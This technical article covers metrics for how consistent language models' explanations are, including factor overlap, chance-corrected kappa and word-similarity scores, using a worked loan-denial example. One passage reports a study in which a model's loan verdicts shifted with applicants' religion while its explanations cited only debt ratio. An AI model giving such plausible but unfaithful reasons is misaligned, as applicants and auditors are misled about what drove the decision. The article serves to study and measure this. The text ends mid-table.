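# Metrics for the Consistency of Natural-Language Explanations from Language Models

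## What is compared when explanations are scored for consistency

A large language model that decides a case, such as whether to grant a loan, can give both a decision, called the verdict, and a written account of its reasons, called an explanation or rationale. When given the same case several times, a model often reaches the same verdict but gives different reasons. Consistency metrics measure how far the explanations agree, usually as a number between 0 and 1. Some count the factors that appear in both of two explanations, some compare wording or meaning, some check whether one explanation entails another, and some use the model's behavior on related inputs.

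Lending is a good place to see why anyone would want such a number. In the United States a creditor that refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice listing the "principal reasons", and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the law requires those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. Suppose a lender puts one invented application to a language model four times. The verdict is "deny" in all four runs, with these explanations:

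- R1: "Denied because the debt ratio is too high and the credit history is short."
- R2: "The applicant's record of borrowing is brief, and too much of her income already goes on debt."
- R3: "Denied because the debt ratio is too high and a payment was missed."
- R4: "Denied because the credit history is short; the debt ratio is not too high."

R2 paraphrases R1, giving the same two reasons but sharing little wording with it beyond "debt" and a few small connecting words. R3 keeps the debt ratio but replaces the short credit history with a missed payment. R4 reuses every word of R1 except "and" but adds a "not", so it contradicts R1 by rejecting one of its two reasons. An applicant who received R1 would have reason to start paying down debt, but one who received R4 would not.

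### How one verdict comes with different reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, which is called sampling. The new token is added to the text and affects the probabilities at the next step. R1 and R3 are identical up to and including the word "and". The next token was "the" in one run and "a" in the other, and the two sentences went on to give different reasons.

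The temperature, T, sets how random the draw is. If token i has score z(i), its probability is exp(z(i)/T) divided by the sum of exp(z(j)/T) over all the candidate tokens j. Suppose the only candidates are "the" and "a", and "the" scores one point higher. At T = 1 the model writes "the" 73% of the time and "a" 27%. At T = 0.5 the split is 88 to 12, and at T = 0.1 "a" turns up about once in 22,000 draws. Temperature affects the reasons in an explanation as well as the wording. In *LIFT* (2025), a study of a language model that predicts truck-driving risk, the importance assigned to some variables overlapped heavily across ten tests at a temperature of 1.0, so their ranking was unstable. The rankings stabilized as the temperature fell towards 0.01.

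Runs at T = 0 often differ, even though the model always takes the top-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different total. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that in models that reason at length, a tiny rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought. Some recent models also don't let users change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error when a request sets a non-default value. A consistency score therefore describes a model under particular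 sampling conditions, and scores from different temperatures are hard to compare.

It also matters whether the reasons come before or after the verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes systems that predict and then explain, systems that explain and then predict, and systems that generate both jointly. In the loan example, the model writes "deny" first, so the random sampling of words in the reasons cannot change the verdict. If the reasons had come first, sampling "a" instead of "the" could have affected the verdict.

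The evidence that order matters is uneven. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), switching the order significantly changed GPT-4's labelling accuracy on three of five datasets, mostly in favour of giving the label first, but made no significant difference to Gemini 1.5. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested newer models as judges of Korean customer-support dialogues. It measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. When the models wrote a rationale before the verdict, average kappa between different providers' models rose from 0.55 to 0.64 in Korean and from 0.71 to 0.78 in English.

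Asking a model for an explanation can also change its decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) had models choose between risky options with no explanation, with one sentence of explanation, and with full mathematical reasoning. The choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed stable, but those of Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo3-32B-Think shifted significantly when the models had to show the mathematics. So if a lender's live system returns decisions without explanations, a test that asks for explanations may not measure quite the same decisions.

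By default, Claude Opus 5 reasons through a problem before writing its visible reply, and Anthropic omits the text of that reasoning from the response. Even when the reply gives reasons before a verdict, the model may have already reached that verdict in its hidden reasoning, which a metric applied to the reply does not compare.

### Consistency, faithfulness and plausibility

Consistency is agreement among explanations of one decision, or among decisions on related inputs. It is a relation between outputs, so an evaluator can compute it without knowing how the model produced them. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models' explanations of their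 own decisions tend to be highly plausible but questionably faithful. They attribute the plausibility partly to developers optimising the models to write coherent, helpful text.

An experiment on loan approval shows how the three properties differ. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of synthetic applications. The applications in one pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one and approved the other, and neither explanation cited religion. Both explanations discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which the model treated as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

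A single flip like this could be chance, since the experiment took one response per version of an application. But across 2,500 applications, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap far too large for chance, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the verdict flipped. The debt-ratio explanation for the refusal is plausible, because lenders do turn people down over debt. It is unfaithful if the religious sentence changed the verdict, as the wider pattern suggests such sentences sometimes did. The model could still give the same explanation in every run, which would make its explanations perfectly consistent. Whether consistent explanations are nevertheless more likely to be faithful is an empirical question.

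*Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) uses "consistency" in a related but different sense, to mean how often different models reach the same answer after reading the same explanation. On a set of medical calculations, sharing the reasoning text raised that figure from 25% to 66%. This measures an explanation's effect on the models that read it, so several explanations could each score well and still conflict with one another.

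### Four steps from texts to a score

Every metric of agreement among explanations follows the same four steps: collect the explanations, choose a unit of comparison, score pairs, and average.

The evaluator first collects N explanations of one case, each in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. One explanation is weak evidence about a model because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, the same model can give different explanations for identical input. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models each of 150 medical exam questions ten times, at a temperature of 0.7.

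The evaluator also chooses a unit of comparison, which can be the whole text, the separate claims in it, or the factors it cites. A cited factor is a feature of the case that an explanation names as a reason for the verdict. R1 as a whole text is one sentence. Its claims are "the debt ratio is too high" and "the credit history is short", and its factors are the debt ratio and the credit history. R4 mentions the debt ratio only to rule it out, so the credit history is the one factor it cites, and a program that merely searched for the phrase "debt ratio" would wrongly count it as a cited factor. Bolla and colleagues used two units on the same runs. They compared the full reasoning texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers built so that texts of similar meaning tend to lie close together, and they separately compared the short lists of clinical concepts that the model named as key.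 For GPT-4o-mini, the average score was 0.89 for the reasoning texts and 0.13 for the concept lists.

The third step gives each pair of explanations a pair score. Most metrics run from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (a match), and they differ mainly in what counts as a match.

The last step is averaging. N explanations form N(N−1)/2 pairs, because each of the N can pair with N−1 others and this counts every pair twice. The usual consistency score is the mean over all of them:

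consistency = (sum of all pair scores) ÷ (N(N−1)/2)

The four loan explanations make six pairs, and the ten runs in Bolla and colleagues' study make 45. Each explanation appears in N−1 pairs, or 2/N of the total, so one odd explanation affects half of the pairs when there are four explanations and a fifth when there are ten. Different patterns of similarity can also produce the same mean. If four explanations form two groups of two, identical within each group and with nothing in common between groups, two of the six pairs score 1 and the mean is 0.33. Four explanations that all resemble one another slightly can have the same mean.

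Averaging consistency scores over cases hides differences between the cases. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) compared DeepSeek's answers to the same 44 questions about one scientific paper across eight separate runs, pair by pair. The mean similarity over the 28 pairs of runs was 0.664. Similarity differed little between pairs (0.631 to 0.700) but a good deal between questions. Answers about the data and sources the scientific paper used averaged 0.750, while answers to open-ended questions varied more. Explanations of loan decisions could easily vary in consistency from case to case too, because a clear-cut application leaves a model fewer reasons to choose among than a borderline one.

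The alternative to pairwise averaging is to compare every explanation with a single reference and average the N scores. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) used one human rater's rationales as the reference. For 100 explanations, this method needs 100 comparisons instead of 4,950, but it measures agreement with the reference rather than agreement among the explanations. If R1 is the reference, R3 shares one of its reasons, the debt ratio, and R4 shares the other, the credit history. An average against R1 never compares R3 with R4, which have no reason in common, and R4 flatly denies one of R3's reasons. The score also depends heavily on which reference is chosen. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that people, too, give different valid explanations of the same decision, and that a single reference turns one of them into the standard.

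### Agreement on the verdict and agreement on the reasons

Before averaging, the evaluator has to group the explanations by verdict. All four loan runs ended in "deny", so they form a single group. If a fifth run had approved the loan, its reasons should differ from the others, and including them would lower the score because of a disagreement about the verdict.

The opposite error is less obvious. Explanations of opposite verdicts can be almost alike, which raises the score. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) collected 71 pairs in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under two different prompts. With the passages attributing the answer removed, the reasoning texts had an average similarity of 0.784, 96% of the figure for pairs that agreed on the answer. In one pair, both texts gave the same three facts about a Japanese astronomer, a comet and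 a guitar teacher before reaching opposite answers. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed when its answer did. Flips caused by sampling may differ somewhat from these flips caused by a change of prompt, but they would create the same problem for a similarity score.

Agreement on the verdict has its own measures, which can give different scores for the same runs. For example, four of five runs might end in "deny" and one in "approve". *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses the share of responses that give the most common answer, here 0.8. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses the share of pairs that agree. If n(k) of the n runs give verdict k, that share is the sum of n(k)(n(k)−1) over all verdicts, divided by n(n−1), which is 0.6 here. Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two sets of judgements, starts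 from the same share. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses an entropy-based measure, which falls quickly as soon as verdicts begin to spread and gives 0.28 here. Recent models can be very steady by any of these measures. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Fleiss' kappa over three repeats of the same request ranged from 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and five of the six models reached at least 0.85.

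Two methods measure agreement on reasons by comparing only explanations that support the same answer. Shukla and colleagues propose a score for mathematical reasoning but have not yet reported results. They compute it only among the explanations behind the most common answer, and give no score when there are fewer than two. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, compare the explanations within each label and then average across labels. If ten runs split six to four, the first method uses the 15 pairs within the majority. The second also uses the six pairs within the minority, and averaging across labels gives both groups equal weight. Neither method uses the 24 pairs in which the explanations support different answers.

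Agreement on answers can be much higher than agreement on explanations. In Bolla and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer in 92% of runs, but the average overlap between its lists of key concepts was only 0.13. That average covers all 45 pairs of runs, so pairs with different answers might account for some of the low overlap, but not much. At 92% agreement, at least five pairs in six share an answer, and even if the other pairs had no concepts in common, the average among same-answer pairs would be below 0.2. The study found a similar gap between different models. MiniMax and MedGemma gave the same answer 94% of the time but shared only 9.3% of their cited concepts.

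*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found something similar when several models rated the same texts from the same prompt. On sentiment, the models' ratings correlated fairly well, but the average similarity of their justifications was only 0.69. In a contrasting example from the study, two models pointed to the same feature of the text but gave ratings at opposite extremes for political risk. They disagreed over whether that feature was a political risk at all.

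## Overlap of the factors that explanations cite

Two explanations can give the same reasons in different words, so factor-overlap metrics ignore the wording. An evaluator lists the factors each explanation cites, merges different names for the same factor, and measures how far the lists agree. Most of the formulas are older than large language models. Some come from statistics, where researchers wanted to know whether an algorithm that selects useful variables picks the same ones each time it runs. Others come from work on methods that assign a numerical importance to each of a model's inputs.

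### Turning an explanation into a list

The evaluator can fix the possible factors in advance, search the text for keywords, or have a second language model read it.

With a fixed list, the model can cite only the factors named in the prompt. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) used such a list in a test where models matched clients with financial advisors. Each model had to name the three client features that most influenced its choice, using only the names of the 18 fields in the client's profile. Researchers then don't need to extract factors from the explanation, but the model can't cite a reason that has no field of its own.

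Keyword search can be applied to free text, but it fails badly on the loan example. Suppose a program looks for "debt ratio", "credit history" and "payment was missed". R2 contains none of these phrases, so its list is empty, while R4's list wrongly includes the debt ratio. R1 then has nothing in common with R2 and matches R4 perfectly.

A second language model can recognise that a brief "record of borrowing" is a short credit history, and it can take account of the "not" in R4. But the lists of factors it extracts can vary from run to run, which would give even identical explanations a score below 1. An evaluator should therefore run the extractor several times on one text before attributing disagreement to the model being tested. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, combine a language model with rules to break a model's reasoning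 about a logic puzzle into separate claims. Their pipeline merges the claims that a language model extracts from scratch with those from a rule-based extractor, which a language model supplements, and then screens the merged claims.

The evaluator also has to decide when differently named factors count as one. A missed payment and a short credit history could both go under "credit record". If the evaluator merges them, R1, R2 and R3 all cite the same two factors, and the mean Jaccard score (defined below; 1 is a perfect match) of the four loan explanations rises from 0.44 to 0.75.

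Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, dealt with this by merging cruxes at three levels of strictness. A "crux" is a question on which a model's repeated forecasts of one event disagree and whose answer may have changed the forecast. Two cruxes matched at the strict level if they addressed the same underlying point, at the middle level if resolving one would necessarily resolve the other, and at the broad level if settling either would end the same dispute between two forecasts. The main result held at all three levels.

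Another option is to keep similar factors separate and give partial credit when one explanation cites "debt ratio" and another cites "monthly repayments". *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several formulas that do this.

### The formulas and what they ignore

Let A and B be the sets of factors that two explanations cite. The Jaccard index divides the number of factors they share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

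Jaccard = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

The index ignores the order of the factors, their weights, and whether each one counts for or against the applicant. If neither explanation cites any factors, the index is 0 ÷ 0, and the evaluator has to choose a value by convention.

The overlap coefficient divides by the length of the shorter list instead:

overlap coefficient = |A ∩ B| ÷ min(|A|, |B|)

Two lists score 1 if the longer one contains every reason in the shorter one, however many others it includes. Because the gene sets varied in size, *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) reported both measures in a study of models that selected important genes from a table of statistics.

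*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) provides measures that account for the order of features and the direction of their effects. The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as SHAP and LIME, which give each input feature a signed number for its contribution to a prediction. When asked what counts as disagreement between two explanations, 21 stressed the set of top features, 19 whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, and 18 the order of the top features. Sixteen also checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in loan approvals. Nearly all the data scientists said that importance values were not directly comparable between methods.

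Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Several of them look only at the k most important factors in each explanation:

feature agreement = (factors in both top-k lists) ÷ k

rank agreement = (factors in the same position in both top-k lists) ÷ k

sign agreement = (factors in both top-k lists with the same direction) ÷ k

Feature agreement is closely related to the Jaccard index and, like it, does not account for the factors' position or direction. Signed rank agreement, the strictest of the six metrics, counts a factor only if both explanations give it the same position and direction.

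Rank agreement counts a shared factor only if it has the same position in both lists. The lists "debt ratio, credit history, income" and "missed payment, debt ratio, credit history" share two factors in the same relative order, but score 0 because the new factor at the top moves the others down a place. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, applied this measure to GPT models' explanations of their own answers. They asked the models which words in a question were important for the answer, repeated the request with ten paraphrases of the question or five samples at a temperature of 1.0, and averaged the rank agreement with the original explanation at k = 3.

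Sign agreement ignores the order of factors but detects when an explanation gets a factor's direction wrong, which the unsigned measures miss. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, gave a small language model the four main drivers of a credit-risk prediction, with their directions, and asked it to write the explanation. In a case they audited, the model described three of the four as raising the risk, although the figures in the prompt showed them lowering it. Feature agreement would count all three as matches.

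Kendall's tau, written τ, compares relative order. If both explanations rank the same n factors, those factors form n(n−1)/2 pairs. Let C be the number of pairs that both explanations put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Then, without ties,

τ = (C − D) ÷ (n(n−1)/2)

Kendall's τ ranges from −1, when two explanations rank the factors in opposite orders, to 1, when the orders are identical. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of factor pairs that both explanations put in the same order, and τ is twice that share minus 1. If evaluators compute τ only over shared factors, they ignore every factor that only one explanation cites, so two long lists with only two factors in common can still score 1 if they rank those two in the same order.

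Two explanations often cite similar sets of factors but rank them differently. Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared 80% of their top ten features, but Kendall's τ was only 0.43 and not statistically significant. If τ covers the eight shared features, the two methods ranked 20 of the 28 pairs in the same order.

### The loan explanations under each measure

In the table, "reasons" counts only the factors cited as reasons, so R4 has just the credit history. "Mentions" counts every factor in the text, including the debt ratio that R4 rejects.

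| Pair | Jaccard, keywords | Jaccard, mentions | Jaccard, reasons | Overlap coefficient, reasons | Rank agreement, reasons, k = 2 | Sign agreement, mentions, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1–R2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R1–R3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R1–R4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R2–R3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R2–R4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
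| R3–R4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The same four sentences score anywhere from 0.17 to 0.67, depending on the scoring method. Counting every factor a sentence mentions, instead of only those it gives as reasons, raises the mean Jaccard score from 0.44 to 0.67, because R1 and R4 then each score 1.

Counting only reasons is better, but it still doesn't detect the contradiction between R1 and R4. They score 1/2, higher than the 1/3 for R1 and R3, although R1 is compatible with R3 and not with R4. Once the evaluator drops the debt ratio from R4's list, the index treats a denied factor the same as an omitted one. Sign agreement over all mentions accounts for the denial and gives both pairs 1/2.

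Rank agreement for R1 and R2 is zero because R2 lists the reasons in reverse order, and τ is −1, the lowest possible value. Both scores are misleading, since R2 mentions the credit history first but nothing in R2 indicates that it matters more than the debt ratio. Measures of order only make sense when the prompt asks the model to rank its reasons. They also need lists of some length. τ is undefined for the other five pairs because only R1 and R2 have two reasons in common.

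### How much overlap chance produces

Two explanations whose factors were chosen at random would still share some by chance, and would share more when there were fewer factors to choose from. If each cites k factors out of the same n, any factor in one list has a k/n chance of being in the other, so the expected number of shared factors is k²/n. Kuncheva derives this result from the hypergeometric distribution in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*. Feature agreement divides the number of shared factors by k, so its chance level is k/n.

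The Jaccard index takes a little more work because its denominator changes with the overlap. If the lists share r factors, they contain 2k − r different factors between them, so the index is r/(2k − r). For k = 3 the possible values are 0, 1/5, 1/2 and 1. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the probability of sharing exactly r factors is

P(r) = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) ÷ C(n, k)

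Eighteen factors give 816 possible lists of three. For any given list, 455 of these share no factors with it, 315 share one, 45 share two and one is identical. The expected Jaccard score for a list chosen at random is therefore (315 × 1/5 + 45 × 1/2 + 1) ÷ 816, or 0.106.

In a task with only four factors, there are four possible lists of three. One is identical to the given list and scores 1, and the other three each share two factors with it and score 1/2, so the expected score for a randomly chosen list is (1 + 3 × 1/2) ÷ 4, or 0.625. A raw score of 0.6 would therefore be strong agreement in a task with 18 factors but slightly worse than random in a task with four.

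Chance agreement explains at least part of the difference between measures in Krishna and colleagues' results on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants with seven features. They compared the top five features from each explanation method, and the methods scored somewhat higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other measures. But random lists of five out of seven features have a feature agreement of 0.71 on average, and random orderings have a pairwise rank agreement of 0.5, while the chance level for rank agreement is only 1/7, or 0.14.

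The methods also agreed less on a German credit dataset with 20 features. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the larger number of features may be one reason. This fits, because the rank agreement expected by chance is 1/n for n features, which falls to 0.05 with 20.

### Correcting for chance

The usual correction rescales the score so that chance level becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

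corrected score = (observed − expected) ÷ (maximum − expected)

In an example from Kuncheva, two lists of three features out of ten have two in common. Lists chosen at random would share 0.9 features on average, so the corrected score is (2 − 0.9) ÷ (3 − 0.9), or 0.52. With only four features to choose from, the average would be 2.25 and the same overlap would score −0.33.

This index requires lists of equal length, but the lists from free explanations vary in length, as R4 illustrates. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 existing measures and found that the Jaccard index had every property they wanted except correction for chance. They proposed a measure that handles lists of any length and proved that it equals Kuncheva's index when the lengths are equal. They also proved that it equals Fleiss' kappa if each run is treated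 as a judge who labels every available factor "cited" or "not cited".

Suppose the loan application has ten fields. The four runs agree on the seven fields that none of them cites. They split three to one on the debt ratio, the credit history and the missed payment, so half of the six pairs of runs agree on each of these fields. The observed agreement is (7 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 0.85. The runs cite 7 of the 40 combinations of run and field, or 17.5%, so two labels drawn at random at that rate would agree with probability 0.175² + 0.825², or 0.711. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.711) ÷ (1 − 0.711), or 0.48.

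If the application had contained only the three fields that the explanations cited, kappa would have been −0.03. Nogueira and colleagues adopt a common scale on which values below 0.40 are poor and values from 0.40 to 0.75 are intermediate to good. The same explanations can therefore fall in either band, depending on how many fields the application contains. This is correct, because agreeing on reasons is harder when there are more to choose from, but a published score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how many factors were available.

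Kappa for a single case doesn't correct for a model's tendency to cite the same factors in every case. A model that cites the debt ratio and the credit history for every refusal, whatever the application contains, would get a kappa of 1 on each one. Krippendorff's alpha can correct for this. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and an evaluator can choose how to measure disagreement between two labels. For example, each explanation's whole list of factors can be its label, with disagreement measured as 1 minus the Jaccard index. Observed disagreement is calculated between explanations of the same case, and expected disagreement between explanations drawn from all the cases together. If a model gives much the same reasons everywhere, expected disagreement is low, and alpha stays near zero unless the reasons follow the case.

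Free text poses a further problem, because nobody knows how many factors the model had to choose from. Reber and colleagues addressed this with a shuffled baseline when they tested whether a model could predict the cruxes on which its own forecasts would later differ. They pooled up to 25 predicted cruxes with up to 25 actual ones, grouped the paraphrases into clusters, and measured the share of clusters that contained both kinds. For the baseline, they kept the same clusters and randomly reassigned the labels "predicted" and "actual".

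On college basketball games the overlap was 13.4%, against a baseline of 39.2%. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus it was 39.9%, against 70.9%. The Metaculus questions had three times the raw overlap but fell further below their baseline, by 31 points compared with 26. This is because the Metaculus cruxes were grouped into larger clusters, with about five per question on average compared with about 20 per basketball game. A cluster with only one crux cannot contain both labels, but a large cluster will nearly always contain both by chance.

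Whether a measure corrects for chance makes a large practical difference. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* tested its formulas on all 16,384 possible pairs of subsets of seven features, and the one formula without a chance correction differed strongly from all the others.

### What fixed factor names change

Pawar and colleagues tested how much the prompt format affects the consistency of the cited factors. They used the advisor recommendation task and a monitoring task, in which models rated the risk of a prompt sent to a chatbot and cited three of eight risk categories, such as profanity or a jailbreak attempt (trying to get around a model's safety rules). Of the 13 formats they compared, 12 let the model name factors in its own words and one supplied the permitted names. They measured positional instability, the fraction of the three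 positions whose text changes when the model gets the same input again. It equals 1 minus rank agreement at k = 3, without merging synonyms.

| Task | Own words | Fixed names |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor recommendation | 0.929 | 0.235 |
| Prompt monitoring | 0.858 | 0.240 |

The figures compare the fixed-name prompt with an otherwise matched prompt that allowed free wording, so differences in tone or layout don't explain the gap. The gap could arise because fixed names stop "retirement planning" and "planning for retirement" from counting as different factors. The list may also change what the model chooses, by directing it to the same few fields each time or by forcing a mixed reason, such as modest savings close to retirement, into a single field.

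Separating these effects would require assigning the free-text answers to the 18 fields and recomputing the instability. If the result were 0.4, for example, paraphrase would account for 0.53 of the drop in the advisor task, and a change in what the models cite would account for the other 0.17. Pawar and colleagues report no such recoding, so the split is unknown.

Coincidence can't account for the drop. A model that picked names at random from a list of 18 would change a given position 17 times out of 18, an instability of 0.944, and with only four names the instability would still be 0.75. Paraphrase probably accounts for most of the drop. The study queried its models at a temperature of 0, and it would be odd if they changed nearly every underlying reason when writing freely but fewer than a quarter of them when given a list. This is a guess, though, and the figures are also compatible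 with the list steering the models quite strongly.

Low overlap between free-text lists is weak evidence that a model's reasons vary, unless the evaluator has merged synonyms carefully. The remaining instability of about 0.24 is more informative, because these models changed about one position in four even when choosing from a fixed list at the lowest temperature.

A prompt can also raise agreement by supplying the answer. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, had three language models explain the predictions of separate credit-risk models that used 24 features of a loan. The language models almost always reproduced the right set of features when the prompt contained the correct ranking, but without it their rankings generally agreed poorly with the correct one.

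### Overlap between models

Pawar and colleagues also compared the factors that different models cited for the same input. The average overlap was 0.676 in advisor recommendation and 0.729 in prompt monitoring, so the models appear to agree more on monitoring. The researchers describe the score as feature-set overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 but give no formula. It could be the Jaccard index or the number of shared factors divided by three, though the conclusion is much the same either way.

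In advisor recommendation, all 18 fields were available every time, so the chance level is 0.106 for the Jaccard index and 0.167 for the share of the three cited fields that match. The models' lists overlapped far more than random lists would, with chance-corrected scores of 0.64 and 0.61 respectively.

Prompt monitoring is harder to correct, because each prompt contained only three or four of the eight risks. If models could cite any of the eight, the chance level is 0.26 or 0.375, and the corrected score is 0.63 or 0.57. If they cited only risks that were present, the chance level for a prompt with four risks is 0.625 or 0.75, and the corrected score is 0.28 or slightly below zero. For a prompt with three risks, only one list would be possible, so models would always agree. The average of 0.729 is low enough to suggest that models sometimes cited risks that weren't there, so the correct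 chance level is probably between these two cases. Prompt monitoring loses its lead under all of these assumptions.

The comparison also includes fewer than eight distinct models. Four of the eight are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort, so 6 of the 28 pairs compare one model with itself. Those six pairs averaged 0.827 in advisor recommendation, which means the other 22 averaged about 0.63.

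Unlike overlap, agreement on the order of factors was higher in advisor recommendation (0.873) than in monitoring (0.776), among pairs of models that shared at least two factors. If this measure is the share of factor pairs that both models put in the same order, chance level is 0.5 in both tasks, so comparing the tasks is fairer here than it is for overlap.

### What these metrics reward

A model can raise its score by citing fewer reasons. If it always cites the debt ratio and adds a second reason that differs every time, any two of its explanations have a Jaccard score of 1/3. If it cites only the debt ratio, the score is 1, though the applicant learns less. The overlap coefficient favors short explanations even more, because a single reason scores 1 against any longer list that includes it. Shortening explanations raises the score only when the model consistently gives the same main reason.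 Cutting the four loan explanations down to the reason they mention first would lower their mean from 0.44 to 0.33, because two of them start with the debt ratio and two with the credit history.

Stock reasons can also score well, because the Jaccard index measures overlap regardless of whether the reasons fit the case or are true. Riasat had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each choose 20 genes from the same table in ten runs. In a task with borderline statistics, all three had a Jaccard score of 1.00 between runs, but their scores against the correct list were 0.14, 1.00 and 0.00. The models were selecting genes, not giving explanations, but the index compares lists of reasons in the same way.

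Overlap also favours factors that stand out. In the monitoring task of Pawar and colleagues, models cited jailbreak attempts more often than any other risk present in the prompt, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had a larger measured influence on the ratings. Jailbreak attempts are conspicuous, and if several models cite one, their explanations will overlap whether or not it affected the rating.

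## Similarity of wording and of embeddings

An evaluator can compare the texts of two explanations directly, without listing their factors. This requires no extractor and no decision about which factors count as the same. Some measures count the words that the explanations share, and others compare embeddings, which should give credit for a paraphrase. Both kinds can give a high score to two explanations that differ only by the word "not".

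### Measures of shared wording

The simplest measure applies the Jaccard index to words instead of factors. R1 and R2 share "the", "is", "and", "too" and "debt", which is 5 of the 23 different words in the two texts, so they score 0.22. R1 and R3 share 9 of 16 words and score 0.56. R1 and R4 share 11 of 13 and score 0.85. R2, the paraphrase of R1, therefore scores lowest, and R4, which contradicts R1, scores highest. The mean over all six pairs is 0.41, close to the 0.44 from the factor lists, although the two measures give very different scores for R1 and R2.

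Evaluators often delete common words first, so that "the" and "is" don't count as agreement, but here that makes the measure worse. The standard English list of such words in NLTK, a Python library, includes "not". Without the listed words, R1 and R4 have the same vocabulary and score 1, while the score for R1 and R2 falls to 0.07. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* removed the words on this list from rationales before comparing their embeddings.

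Three other measures take word order into account. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, looks at runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words. It takes the share of each that also occurs in the other text, p(1) to p(4), and combines them:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p(1) × p(2) × p(3) × p(4))^(1/4)

The brevity penalty is below 1 when the scored text is shorter than the text it is compared with. When R4 is scored against R1, the four shares are 13/14, 10/13, 6/12 and 3/11, and BLEU is 0.56.

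ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of L/m and L/n, or 2L/(m + n). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides L by the length of the reference text alone. The harmonic mean is better suited to measuring consistency because neither of the two explanations being compared is a reference.

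Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity.

Cosine similarity can also measure shared wording. Each text becomes a list of word counts, x for one and y for the other, and the score is

cosine = (sum of x(i)y(i)) ÷ (√(sum of x(i)²) × √(sum of y(i)²))

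The last column of the table compares R1 with a copy that has one extra word: "the debt ratio is *not* too high".

| Measure | R1–R2, paraphrase | R1–R3, one reason changed | R1–R4, contradiction | R1 with "not" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word Jaccard | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Word-count cosine | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
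| Edit similarity | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

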